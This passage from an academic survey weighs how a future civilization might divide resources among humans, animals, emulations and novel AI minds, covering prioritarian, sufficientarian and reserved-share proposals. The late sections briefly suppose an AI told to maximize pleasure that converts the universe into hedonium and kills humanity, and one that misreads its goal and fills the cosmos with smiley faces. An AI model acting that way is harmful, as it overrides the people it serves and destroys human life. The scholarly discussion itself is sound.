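Equal welfare benefits humans only because they are the least efficient kind in the example. Suppose a fifth kind needs a thousand times as many resources as humans do for the same welfare. Equalizing welfare would give it 99.8% of all resources, and every kind would have a welfare of about 0.1 instead of 65.7. This is Harsanyi's expensive treatment example on the scale of galaxies. It is also the reverse of crowding out, since an extremely inefficient kind absorbs the resources instead of an extremely efficient one.

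These figures all measure the total welfare of a kind. The results are quite different if we compare the welfare of individuals instead. Suppose novel AI minds are worth 1,000 per unit because each has a life exactly as good as a human's and uses a thousandth of the resources. Then no individual of either kind is worse off than another, whether humans get half the resources or a millionth of them, so concern for the worst-off individual gives no reason to give humans more. If an animal's life contains a hundredth of the welfare of a human life, the worst-off individuals are animals, however many galaxies animals have.

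### The problem of the mice

Peter Vallentyne raised this problem in *Of Mice and Men* (2005). Even a contented mouse has far less welfare than most humans. If inequality between individuals is bad, and mice count as much as we do, it seems humans ought to give a large part of their resources to mice. Vallentyne called this the Problematic Conclusion.

Shelly Kagan uses a similar argument against *unitarianism*, the view that humans and animals have equal moral status. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, quotes him as saying that unitarians who value equality would have to put out expensive cheese for mice, seeds for birds and carrots for rabbits, which he finds absurd. He thinks it makes little difference whether one wants to reduce inequality, give priority to the worse-off or bring everyone up to a decent minimum, because mice fall so far short of us on all these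 measures.

Crummett points out that the practical conclusion may not follow. If greater mental capacities allow humans to flourish more than mice, they presumably allow humans to suffer more too, so the worst-off individuals may well be human. We can also usually do much more for a human than for a mouse, so someone who gives only moderate extra weight to the worse-off can still favour a large benefit to a human over a piece of cheese for a mouse. But under maximin or leximin, a worse-off mouse gets the cheese regardless of how much the human would benefit.

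Vallentyne suggested comparing individuals by their *fortune*, meaning how well they do relative to their cognitive capacities. By this measure, a mouse that gets most of what a mouse's life can offer is more fortunate than a human who gets half of what a human life can offer. Kagan suggests adjusting the standard of fairness to the individual's moral status, for example by setting a lower decent minimum for mice than for humans.

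These adjustments keep mice from taking priority over humans, but they could give AI minds priority over humans. Suppose a human has a welfare of 50 out of a possible 100, and an AI mind has 500 out of a possible 10,000. The AI mind has ten times the human's welfare but only 5% of its own maximum, compared with the human's 50%, so it is worse off when measured by fortune and has priority.

Crummett doubts that Kagan can use the argument about mice consistently, because a similar argument applies to beings with human-like minds. Elves in fantasy stories have roughly our psychological capacities, so on Kagan's view they have roughly our status, but they live many times longer. Readers don't conclude that society in those stories should discriminate heavily in favour of humans. An elvish philosopher might conclude that humans must have a lower status than elves, which also seems wrong. Crummett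 thinks this is because inequalities bother us much less when they come from nature than when people cause them. If elves lived longer because society gave them resources it denied to humans, we would object.

That leaves Kagan with a choice. If natural inequalities are less objectionable, unitarians can say the same about the gap between humans and mice. If they aren't, we are wrong about the elves, and we can't trust our intuition about mice either. Philosophers disagree about whether natural inequalities are less objectionable. Luck egalitarians want to correct for any disadvantage that people can't control, while social egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson object only to inequalities tied to unjust hierarchies, and wouldn't mind if the inhabitants of one isolated planet were better off than those of another.

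The gap between humans and AI minds would be partly artificial, because engineers would choose how much welfare an AI mind is capable of and the civilization would decide how many galaxies each kind received. So even people who ignore natural inequalities have some reason to care about this one, at least if it gives one kind power over another.

### Group prioritarianism

*Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) argues that the usual theories of priority offer humans no protection against super-beneficiaries. Hong starts from Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary being that turns resources into welfare so efficiently that sacrificing all of humanity to it would maximize total welfare. Nozick thought this an embarrassment for utilitarianism, and Hong agrees that the sacrifice would be wrong. He looks for a theory that can explain why while valuing only welfare and judging acts only by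 their consequences. He doesn't think that other values or moral constraints are obviously mistaken, but he wants people who care only about welfare to have a reason to keep humanity, since it could be dangerous if they all concluded that morality requires replacing it.

He assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. According to a principle he calls *Beneficent Replacement*, the world gets better whenever ten such beings replace one happy human. If the principle is true and 100 happy humans are replaced one at a time, every step improves the world, so the best world in the series has 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans.

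Almost every theory that values only welfare implies this principle, because each replacement raises both total and average welfare. *Prioritarianism*, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, still counts replacement as an improvement, but a smaller one. If each life contributes the square root of its welfare, a human with a welfare of 1 contributes 1, and ten super-beneficiaries with a welfare of 100 contribute 10 each, or 100 in total. Even if welfare beyond the human maximum contributed nothing, ten lives at that maximum would still be better than one. *Critical-level* theories, which count a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, also favour replacement unless the threshold is far above what the best super-beneficiaries enjoy, in which case they favour extinction.

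Hong finds only one kind of theory that doesn't favor replacing humans with super-beneficiaries, a strong *person-affecting* view. On this view, a world can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for some particular person. Creating a happy super-beneficiary doesn't make anyone better off, so replacement is no improvement. But the same is true of creating a happy human, so the view also gives no reason to prefer a future with humans in it.

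A strict person-affecting view also has to treat the two worlds as incomparable. Suppose instead that they were equally good and that one super-beneficiary existed only in the second. Making her happier would make the second world better than the first, though nobody would be better off in it than in the first. Weaker person-affecting views avoid this problem by treating benefits to particular people as one consideration among several, so they can still support replacement on other grounds.

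Hong's solution is to give priority to groups as well as to individuals. He observes that many of us already care about how groups fare. In one of his cases, a nature reserve would allow 100 polar bears to live with 5 units of welfare a year each, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans 1 extra unit each but eliminate the bears. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet building it may seem worse. Likewise, people may favour reparations to a group that was oppressed in the past, even if its members are now as well off as everyone else. Hong thinks that fairness in the distribution of welfare between groups is enough to explain these judgements, though one could also explain them by valuing biodiversity or justice for its own sake.

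His formula for two groups, humans and super-beneficiaries, is

overall goodness = g(total welfare of super-beneficiaries) + g(total welfare of humans)

where g is a *concave* function, meaning that each further unit of a group's welfare adds less than the one before. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get 0.01%, which matches a figure that Shulman and Bostrom had guessed. With the natural logarithm instead of the square root, the groups get about half each. The logarithm of 1,000 times a quantity is the logarithm of the quantity plus a constant, so the greater efficiency of one group has no effect on where the next unit does the most good.

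### From maximizing to maximin

The square root and the logarithm belong to a single family of rules that runs from maximizing to maximin. Let w be a kind's value per unit and x its resources. If all the kinds are moral patients, the best division is the one that maximizes

sum over kinds of (w × x)^(1−r) ÷ (1 − r)

The parameter r measures how strongly the rule favours kinds with little welfare. At r = 0 the formula gives total welfare. At r = 1 it would require dividing by zero, so the logarithm is used instead. In the best division, one more unit of resources adds the same amount to the sum whichever kind receives it, so w^(1−r) × x^(−r) is the same for every kind. Each kind's share x is therefore proportional to w^((1−r)/r).

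| r | Humans | Animals | Emulations | Novel AI minds | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 95.0 | 3.6% |
| 0.75 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 62.7 | 30.1% |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 66.8% |
| 2 | 53.2 | 37.6 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 94.9% |
| Growing without limit | 65.7 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 0.07 | 98.3% |

(The last column uses the probabilities of moral status, as before, but the shares don't.) For any r above zero, every kind gets something, because a small amount of resources adds more to the sum when it goes to a kind with none than it would anywhere else. The share can be tiny, though even 0.1% of a thousand galaxies is one galaxy. The human share rises from a thousandth to a quarter as r goes from 0.5 to 1, and intuitions about polar bears and reparations are far too vague to determine where in that range r should be.

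Hong sets aside doubts about whether AI systems have welfare, to test whether human survival is justifiable in the hardest case. To include those doubts, we can multiply each kind's term by its probability p of moral status, which makes its share proportional to p^(1/r) × w^((1−r)/r). At r = 0.5, humans now get 3.3%, animals 5.3%, emulations 58.8% and novel AI minds 32.7%, so emulations overtake the AI minds. At r = 1, shares are proportional to the probabilities, and humans get 38.5% while AI minds get 3.8%. As r grows further, the probabilities matter less, and the division approaches equal welfare again. In the limit, a kind with a one-in-a-million chance of moral status has the same claim as one that is certain to have it. Extreme priority is therefore as vulnerable to improbable minds as maximizing is, but the improbable minds that cause the problem are very inefficient ones.

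### What group prioritarianism implies for human survival

Adding up the goodness of groups favours having more of them. Hong imagines a single group with a total welfare of 1,000. Somebody slightly oppresses its bald members, which splits it into a bald group with a little under 500 and another group with exactly 500. If g is the square root, goodness rises from about 32 to about 45. Since oppression can't be an improvement, Hong adopts the *Strong Group-Affecting Principle*, under which populations that contain different groups aren't comparable. Creating a new group of happy beings then doesn't make the world better, but creating a group by oppression doesn't make it worse either. Hong admits that this last result is unsavoury.

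Humanity already exists, so he considers three possible futures: one with only humans, one that humans and super-beneficiaries share, and one in which super-beneficiaries replace humans. Humans are among the groups in all three, because those who have already lived count. Super-beneficiaries are among the groups only in the last two. The theory can therefore compare those two, and it ranks replacement below sharing. It can't compare either of them with the all-human future, so it provides no reason to create super-beneficiaries.

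This protects humanity less than it seems to, because under the theory replacement is worse only in comparison with sharing. According to the theory, a civilization that would otherwise have remained entirely human does not make the world worse by creating super-beneficiaries and dying out. Hong considers a similar gap, in which the ten beings that replace each human belong to yet another new group. The theory then doesn't imply that any step makes things worse. He replies that this isn't really in our power, because we would have to treat each new group completely differently in social life. His reply may hold for a society on Earth, but it is less convincing for a civilization that designs minds and can settle them in separate galaxies.

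The theory also depends on how it divides individuals into groups. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, or a standard theory such as total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group, and both favour replacement. Hong suggests that a grouping matters if it helps to explain large differences in welfare, as the distinction between humans and super-beneficiaries does. He doesn't make this a requirement, since he also thinks that a human minority among AIs with human-level welfare should get some priority, for instance through schools and planets suited to humans.

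Critics could abuse Hong's test by inventing groups such as "everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob". Hong replies that we can reject such a group because it obviously deserves no special help. He compares this to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which relies on how similar possible worlds are to our own, when we judge that similarity partly by which counterfactuals seem true. In an earlier draft, posted under the initials FSH, he doubted that anyone could find a good theory of which groups matter. The comparison may make his theory respectable, but it doesn't help people who disagree about which groups matter. If we identify groups by our judgements about who should get more, we can't use those groups to settle who should get more. It is a separate question whether a group can have any claim beyond those of its members.

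Another objection to Hong's theory is that it lets the past affect what we should do now. Suppose Asim is Egyptian, Brandon isn't, and they are equally well off. If ancient Egypt had a golden age that made Egyptians better off in total than everyone else, the theory favours giving a chocolate bar to Brandon. Hong regards this sensitivity to history as an advantage because it also supports reparations. He adds that his theory never implies that giving the bar to either man would make things worse.

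Hong worries most about an objection involving two groups, the Few and the Masses. The Few are a handful of extremely happy royals, and the Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more member of the Few with an okay life. If the Masses are numerous enough to have the larger total welfare, and g is concave enough, the theory implies that we should create the extra royal. Hong considers measuring a group's welfare by Thomas Hurka's *variable value* view, on which extra people add less and less as a population grows and average welfare matters more. He also considers accepting this result, since a rule that always favored the Masses might give all our resources to insects.

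How bad this is depends on r. Suppose the Few have a total welfare of 1,000, the new royal would add 10, and the Masses have a total of 1,000,000. At r = 2, creating the royal does about 20 times as much good as doubling the welfare of the Masses. At r = 1, doubling a group's welfare does the same amount of good however large the group is, so doubling the welfare of the Masses does far more good than creating the royal, which adds only 1% to the welfare of the Few. Below r = 1, the advantage of helping the Masses is even greater. A group prioritarian can therefore avoid this result by keeping r at 1 or lower. In the running example, with every kind's moral status certain, keeping r in that range still allows humans any share up to a quarter.

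## A minimum level of welfare: sufficientarian floors

Priority rules favour whoever has less, however well everyone is doing. *Sufficientarians* think this priority should stop at some level of welfare. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. If everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. For different kinds of mind, this means that once everyone has reached the floor, the remaining resources can go where they do the most good, even if novel AI minds get nearly all of them.

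Paula Casal divided sufficientarianism into a *positive thesis*, that it is especially important for people to have enough, and a *negative thesis*, that inequalities above that level don't matter. Timmer (2021) lists a third, the *shift thesis*, that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough, and notes that both supporters and critics define sufficientarianism by some pair of the three. Farrelly (2007) reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that Casal herself concluded that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them. If the negative thesis is true, humans who have enough have no complaint when AI minds get a million times more.

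In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) argues for the negative thesis by showing what follows without it. Ten people have a welfare of 1, and 15,000 people have a welfare of 98. We can raise the welfare of each of the ten by 50, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate that raises theirs by 1. Suppose the step from 1 to 2 counts for 100, the next step for 99, and so on down to 3 for the step from 98 to 99. These weights strongly favor the worse-off, yet helping the ten scores 37,750 and giving out the chocolates scores 45,000. Steeper weights would only increase the number of chocolates needed to outweigh helping the ten.

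In his second case, we can give fine wine either to ten rich people with a welfare of 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people with a welfare of 90. Crisp sees nothing to be said for putting the merely rich first, even if the two groups were the same size. (Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, resists this example, which he sees as a threat to egalitarianism as well as to priority.)

Crisp explains the cutoff by imagining an impartial spectator who puts herself in everyone's shoes. If she is compassionate, she gives extra weight to the interests of the badly off. Once a being has enough, she no longer feels compassion for it, but she still feels ordinary goodwill. Crisp's *compassion principle* gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for those below the threshold. Among them, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are and the larger the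 benefit is. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and Crisp thinks utilitarianism is plausible there.

### Strict and weighted priority

Absolute priority is a demanding rule. In one of Crisp's cases, the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and the others are all at 26. Crisp accepts that the rule favours raising the one person to 24 over raising everyone else to 100, however many others there are. A more moderate rule would multiply benefits below the threshold by a fixed weight. If there are 1,000 people at 26, they would gain 74,000 in total and the one person would gain 2, so the moderate rule would favour him only if the weight were more than 37,000.

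The choice between the two rules decides whether a floor protects humans from super-beneficiaries. In the running example, suppose that novel AI minds are already above the floor and the other kinds are below it. A unit of resources does an expected 100 times as much good for AI minds as for humans, so a weighted rule brings humans up to the floor only if it gives their welfare a weight of more than 100. The threshold is about 56 for animals and a little over 3 for emulations. With a weight of 50, emulations reach the floor while humans and animals get nothing. If someone designs an AI mind ten times as efficient, all three thresholds rise tenfold, whereas a strict rule gives the same protection however efficient AI minds become.

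Strict priority can also sacrifice little value. Suppose it takes 2 of the 100 units to bring all existing humans up to the floor, 1 unit for animals and 0.1 for emulations, and the rest goes to novel AI minds. About 3% of the value is lost. If the civilization's resources grow tenfold and the populations stay the same, the loss falls to 0.3%, because the resources required to meet a floor depend on the needs of those below it, not on the total available.

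### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Richard Arneson, whom Crisp quotes, doubts that any level of welfare, even a thick and blurry one, marks the point where a person has enough. Crisp answers that we can use compassion to set a principled cutoff. This mostly replaces Arneson's question with the question of when compassion stops, which Crisp discusses only in outline. He rejects tying the cutoff to needs, because we would still feel compassion for a poor group in a very wealthy society even if all their needs were met, and relies on intuition instead.

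One remedy is to make the cutoff gradual. *Sufficiency or Priority?* (Benbaji 2006) describes a weak sufficientarianism on which priority shrinks to nothing as a person approaches the threshold, so drawing the line slightly too high or too low makes little difference. But priority that fades is a weighted priority, which lacks the protection that made a strict floor attractive. A being just below the line could lose out to enough beings above it, or to one that is efficient enough.

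Arbitrariness may not be so serious if bringing everyone up to the floor takes few resources. Doubling the resources needed for the floors described above raises the value forgone from 3% to 6%, a loss a civilization could bear if it guessed wrong. Arbitrariness is much more serious if some beings can't reach the floor at all.

### The cost of the hardest cases

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that strict priority for people below the threshold would consume everything above it. He assumes that a society can afford an adequate income for every healthy person, that it can't prevent every illness, disability, accident and crime that pushes someone below the threshold even if it spends all it has, and that spending more will always rescue more people.

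Suppose, then, that the society lowers its speed limit by one mile per hour. Most people lose a trivial amount of convenience and a few escape death or serious injury, so strict priority requires the change. The same reasoning applies to the next mile per hour, and the next, until cars are gone or further cuts damage the economy so much that more people fall below the threshold than the safer roads save. It also applies to the chocolate industry, since lorries that carry chocolate sometimes hit people. In the end nobody has anything above the threshold, so the minimum is also a maximum. Widerquist thinks examples like Crisp's mislead us because they present a single choice, whereas trivial losses add up to large ones when a society has to make the choice repeatedly.

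The second assumption may hold even for a civilization with many galaxies. Such a civilization could probably prevent accidents and illness much better than ours does, but it would also have far more beings to protect. If there are 10^24 minds and only one in a trillion falls below the floor, a trillion minds are below it.

The problem can also arise with a single being. If a mind's shortfall halves with every galaxy spent on it, the mind never reaches the floor, so a rule that gives absolute priority to any benefit below the floor, however small, would spend every galaxy on it. Crisp's principle avoids this because it gives no priority to trivial benefits. After ten galaxies, the shortfall is about a thousandth of its original size, and the next galaxy can go elsewhere. But this exemption doesn't solve Widerquist's version of the problem, in which each rescue is a large benefit to a different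 being.

Casal and Benbaji have suggested using more than one threshold, with a lower level that nobody should fall below and a higher level above which further benefits don't matter. Widerquist replies that the higher level would then become the maximum, and that for everyone between the two levels, the chocolates would again count against the pain relief. Some sufficientarians may not mind a maximum. The chapter *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* gives them reasons to accept a limit on how much anyone has as well as a minimum.

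Widerquist concludes that benefits above the threshold must get at least some weight. A civilization dividing galaxies could instead keep strict priority for beings below the threshold but cap the resources reserved for them, perhaps at 5%, and use the rest elsewhere even if some beings are still below. That limits the value forgone to 5%, so long as every use of resources has a non-negative expected value, but it could leave some beings permanently without enough although the resources exist.

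### Enough for a mouse, a human and a larger mind

So far the threshold has been a single number. Crisp tests that idea on a contented dog with a welfare of 3 and 1,000 humans in considerable pain, each with a welfare of 6. We can either relieve the humans' pain, raising each to 20, or give the dog better biscuits for life, raising it to 4. If the threshold is 5, the dog gets the biscuits because only the dog is below it. Crisp doesn't dismiss this result, since an impartial spectator might pity the dog for having such limited capacities, and he says he can feel something like that pity himself.

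His tolerance is hard to share at a larger scale, because the problem of the mice returns. If even the best possible mouse life falls below the threshold, every mouse is permanently one of Widerquist's hard cases and takes priority over any human who has enough.

The alternative is a level fitted to each being, along the lines of Vallentyne's fortune. Crisp discusses a version by Jeff McMahan, who also compares an individual's life with the lives of others in certain comparison classes. By this standard a contented dog has enough. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) describes Frankfurt's standard as reasonable contentment, which may also vary with a person's aims and circumstances. This works less well when engineers can choose the aims. A mind built to be content with almost nothing would have almost no claim, and one built to be permanently dissatisfied would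 have an endless claim, unless we could call its discontent unreasonable.

Fitted levels also have the same drawback as fortune when minds have a wide welfare range. If "enough" means half the welfare a being is capable of, an AI mind at 4,000 out of 10,000 has strict priority over a human at 51 out of 100, who already has enough.

We could combine the two standards by setting the floor at half of the being's own maximum or half of a human's, whichever is lower. A mouse then has enough when it is doing well for a mouse, and both the human and the AI mind have enough at 50. This limits the resources needed to meet the floor, but AI minds might reasonably ask why a human life should be the measure for them when it isn't for mice. Crisp offers some support for the human measure. He asks whether the spectator would set a higher threshold if she knew of trillions of beings with much better lives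 than ours, and his intuition is that eighty good years on this planet are enough for any being.

That intuition may not hold for digital minds. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain lives eighty subjective years in 29 days. If eighty years are enough, its owner could delete it at the end of the month without depriving it of anything that has priority. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure towards this kind of turnover, since a newer model can replace an old one immediately. They point out that if dying young is a great deprivation for a being that could have lived very long, such minds would have an especially strong claim to more life.

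### Welfare and resources

Resources would be easier to guarantee than welfare because we can measure them. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) defines sufficiency for public agencies in terms of resources, so that a client receives support if her resources would otherwise be below a set threshold. The paper explicitly sets aside differences in how well people turn resources into wellbeing. That simplification is tolerable for an employment office, but those differences are the main difficulty in setting a floor for different kinds of mind.

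For wild animals, a guarantee of resources might even do harm. Suppose a civilization sets aside a planet as a preserve and leaves it alone. If a pair of frogs there produces 5,000 young over a lifetime and the population is stable, on average two of them survive to breed. The rest starve, get eaten or die of disease, most of them very early. Nobody knows how many of these animals can suffer, or how much, but if they can, a large preserve might contain far more misery than contentment, in which case adding a second planet like it would double the misery.

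The running example assumed that every life is worth living, which gave animals a value per unit of 2. If the average life in the preserve is instead as bad as we had assumed it was good, the value is −2, and with a 0.9 probability of moral status the expected value is −1.8. Giving animals 10% of all resources then reduces total expected value by slightly more than 10% of the maximum. That loss is almost the same as before, but now the animals would have been better off without the guarantee.

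*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that nonhuman animals should also get help, and that reducing suffering, especially severe suffering, deserves great weight. A guarantee for animals could therefore be a limit on how much they suffer. In a preserve, that might mean fewer animals, fertility control, veterinary care, or changes to the animals themselves so that injury hurts less. Conservationists who value wildness would object to much of this and might prefer a smaller, unmanaged preserve.

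The limit would have to apply to the worst moments of a life as well as to the life as a whole. Crisp compares someone whose life has been excellent but who is now dying in pain with someone who is always moderately badly off. A painkiller would add very little to the dying person's life as a whole, yet he thinks compassion favours giving it to her. An animal that lives well for years and is then eaten alive is in a similar position.

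A welfare floor that applies only to individuals who exist can be met by letting a kind die out. The easiest way to prevent animals from suffering, for example, is to have no animals. Similarly, if a civilization gave every living human a wonderful life and made sure that none of them had children, nobody would ever fall below the floor, and humans would be gone within a century or so. A floor prevents neglect, but to keep a kind from disappearing, a civilization would also have to guarantee that some number of that kind will exist.

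### A stipend for minds that can be copied

Too many members can be just as much of a problem. In Shulman and Bostrom's basic-income case, digital minds multiply until an equal stipend no longer keeps a human alive. Suppose, for example, that a fund pays out enough to support 10 billion humans. There are 8 billion humans and a million digital minds. Each digital mind needs a thousandth of what a human needs, and the number of digital minds doubles every month.

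An equal stipend starts at 1.25 times what a human needs to survive. After eleven months there are over 2 billion digital minds, and the stipend is too small for a human to survive on, though it is still hundreds of times what a digital mind needs. If the fund instead guarantees a minimum level of welfare and pays each being only what it needs to reach it, it can support all the humans and 2 trillion digital minds, and it runs short after twenty-one months. The resources one human needs would keep 1,000 digital minds above the floor, so a rule that counts the number of beings helped, as Crisp's does below the threshold, would then sacrifice the humans first. Even a fund a billion times larger would delay the shortfall by less than three years. Hardware could hardly keep doubling every month for that long, but slower growth would only delay the shortfalls.

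Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a safety net covering both humans and digital minds would require rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas one for humans alone would require them only in the very long run. To test whether such rules are fair to digital minds, they imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, because a few enthusiasts could bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover a child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, they argue, it may be acceptable to apply them to digital minds with the same abilities.

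A bond keeps the floor intact because it funds every new mind's stipend in advance. Alternatively, a mind could be made to share its stipend with its copies, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for votes. They note that an exact copy might not be a distinct person, in which case one stipend for the whole set could seem fair. Yet they also hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. If both runs are below the floor, there is twice as much hardship, whether we count them as one person or two.

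The alternative to regulating reproduction is to cap each kind's share. Digital minds as a group could receive a fifth of the fund, however many of them there were. This would protect humans, but once there were more than 2 trillion digital minds, even those who had never copied themselves would fall below the floor because others had. Someone who supports floors because every individual should have enough therefore has good reason to prefer limits on copying, provided that anyone can enforce them.

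### Three minimal levels for humanity

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest three minimums for humanity, without fully endorsing them. They think there is a plausible case for all three, though it gets weaker with each one. First, everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming posthuman. Second, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of all the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. Third, the humans who already exist should control a significant fraction of all resources and wealth, such as 10%, distributed broadly among them.

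A quadrillionth is 10^−15, so for 8 billion people the second minimum takes

8 × 10^9 × 10^−15 = 8 × 10^−6 = 0.0008%

of the total, which is also the most value it can forgo on a linear view. This is about a twelfth of the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom leave to humans in their own example of a compromise. It is still a lot for one person. If the accessible universe contains ten billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a quadrillionth of it is a million stars, which is presumably far more than a fantastically good life requires. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility of including past generations as equal beneficiaries, for instance by carrying out their wishes. If there have been about 100 billion of them, that adds another 0.01%.

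The percentage is small only because there are few claimants. If every new human were entitled to a quadrillionth of the accessible universe and the population doubled every fifty years, humans would be entitled to all of it in about 850 years. The entitlement would have to be limited to the people alive at some date, who could divide their shares among their descendants. A civilization also couldn't extend it to every kind of mind. A commonly quoted estimate is that ten quintillion insects are alive, and giving each a quadrillionth would require 10,000 accessible universes.

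The third minimum is 12,500 times as large as the second. In the running example, it would reduce expected value by 9.9% of the maximum if humans used all of it for themselves. But Bostrom and Shulman propose giving control of a tenth of the universe to humans, who could choose to run digital minds on most of it. Because this minimum is a fraction of the whole, it would stay the same size however many humans or digital minds came to exist.

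## Reserving a fixed share for each kind

Bostrom and Shulman's third minimum, which puts 10% of all resources under human control, amounts to a reserved share. The best-known proposals for reserved shares divide the universe between life from Earth and whatever use of resources produces the most value. Most reserve much less than 10%.

### The Milky Way preserve

Nick Bostrom suggested a preserve of this sort in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström 2014) quotes and criticizes the passage. Bostrom was discussing an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right. If the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the accessible universe into *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so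 we would probably all die. Bostrom's compromise was to let the AI convert everything except a small region such as the Milky Way. About a hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, and humans and other animals would have one galaxy in which to flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into posthumans.

Bostrom claimed only that someone could prefer the preserve and still give great weight to morality, as long as they didn't think morality must always come first. On his assumption, the preserve is morally wrong, since converting the Milky Way as well would produce more pleasure.

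### The three-policy comparison

Shulman and Bostrom later made a similar proposal without assuming that any one moral theory is true. They compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian. They suggest that C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because an economy of digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than ours.

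Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it makes sense, before anyone knows how things will turn out, to make A and B less likely and C more likely. C hedges against being wrong about morality, gives something to people with different moral views, and is a deal that rival parties might accept. Shulman and Bostrom respond to the objection that humans would be an extravagance by saying that most people already approve of protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

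### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe (2022) develop the idea in more detail in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. (A paper with the same title appeared in the journal *Futures* in April 2026, and Baum lists himself as its only author in *Publications*.) They imagine a genie that will grant humanity a single wish. The genie can do anything physics allows but can't do moral reasoning, so humans must tell it which moral framework to follow. If humans ask for as much welfare as possible, the genie may replace them with something better at producing welfare.

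Baum and Owe then ask whether humans should accept replacement by something superior in every morally relevant respect. It seems good to make things better, and belonging to a particular species doesn't seem to matter in itself. But human extinction seems a terrible loss, and it seems unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they care about. Someone who cared about other animals and not about humans would be just as troubled if the genie offered to replace all life on Earth.

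Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and some region around it for the life already here, and optimizing the rest of the accessible cosmos for moral value. They leave open where the boundary should be, what the genie should optimize for, and what should happen inside the preserve. The boundary could enclose the Solar System or even the Milky Way. Humans have sent only five probes on their way out of the Solar System, so Baum and Owe think life on Earth could continue much as before, with some limits on astronomy and space missions. However, it would lose the chance to spread beyond the preserve.

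Science fiction writers had explored similar arrangements. In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), Earth is left to biological and enhanced humans while computerized minds run on hardware across the Solar System. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), AIs instead take over Earth and the inner Solar System and push humans outwards.

A maximizer will ask why optimization should stop at the boundary. If we value ecosystems for their richness and diversity, it may be better to turn a desert into a forest than to preserve the desert, and by the same reasoning it may be better to optimize Earth. Baum and Owe accept this logic and agree that it is wrong to favour a species just because it is that species. They still prefer the compromise, though they admit they can't definitively reject the objection. They also suggest that their division could be the best outcome, not just a compromise, because preserving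 something might have a finite value of its own that exceeds the gains from optimization on Earth, with its biosphere, but not elsewhere. A maximizer who thinks that only welfare matters would deny that preservation has value of its own.

Some environmental philosophers would object to optimizing anything. They see value in natural processes even where nothing lives, and consider it parochial to impose values from Earth on other worlds. Baum and Owe reply that Earth is clearly worth far more than any other known planet. It is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, so turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. This argument strongly supports making more living planets, but its support for making hedonium is weaker, because hedonium isn't much like Earth either.

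Someone else might want optimized minds and life from Earth to live side by side. Humans could get help with their problems, and the optimized minds might enjoy having humans around as pets or historical curiosities. Baum and Owe doubt that Earth would be preserved without some separation, though they could accept a blurred boundary. They also consider whether the cosmos could contain infinite value. Since infinity plus any number is still infinity, every plan with some chance of infinite value might then be equally good. They leave this problem unsolved, but it isn't a reason to prefer maximizing, because the maximizer's comparisons fail in the same way.

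Separation would also limit the damage if the technology went wrong. An AI told to maximize happiness might misinterpret the instruction and fill the cosmos with worthless smiley faces. Life on Earth would survive if the mistake stayed outside the boundary. A division that most people can accept may also prevent a war over what to wish for, a serious danger in a world with thousands of nuclear weapons. Baum and Owe warn that such an agreement might still be unfair, because most of those affected can't take part in it and the decision determines which of them will ever exist.

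Baum and Owe describe several variants. In an *Earth-Cosmos Ternary*, the AI finds a better way to optimize after it has already converted the regions nearest to Earth. The original dilemma returns, and the AI resolves it the same way, by leaving those regions alone and using the new method further out. A *pienary* divides the cosmos into slices, not necessarily equal, and optimizes each for a different set of moral values, so the whole world doesn't have to agree on one set. *Indigenous Cosmic Cheese* adds preserves around other inhabited planets and places of special moral significance, like the holes in a Swiss cheese. Baum and Owe want to avoid repeating in space what happened to many Indigenous peoples on Earth. A further version optimizes the regions around other civilizations' worlds for those civilizations' values, since human values might not be the best.

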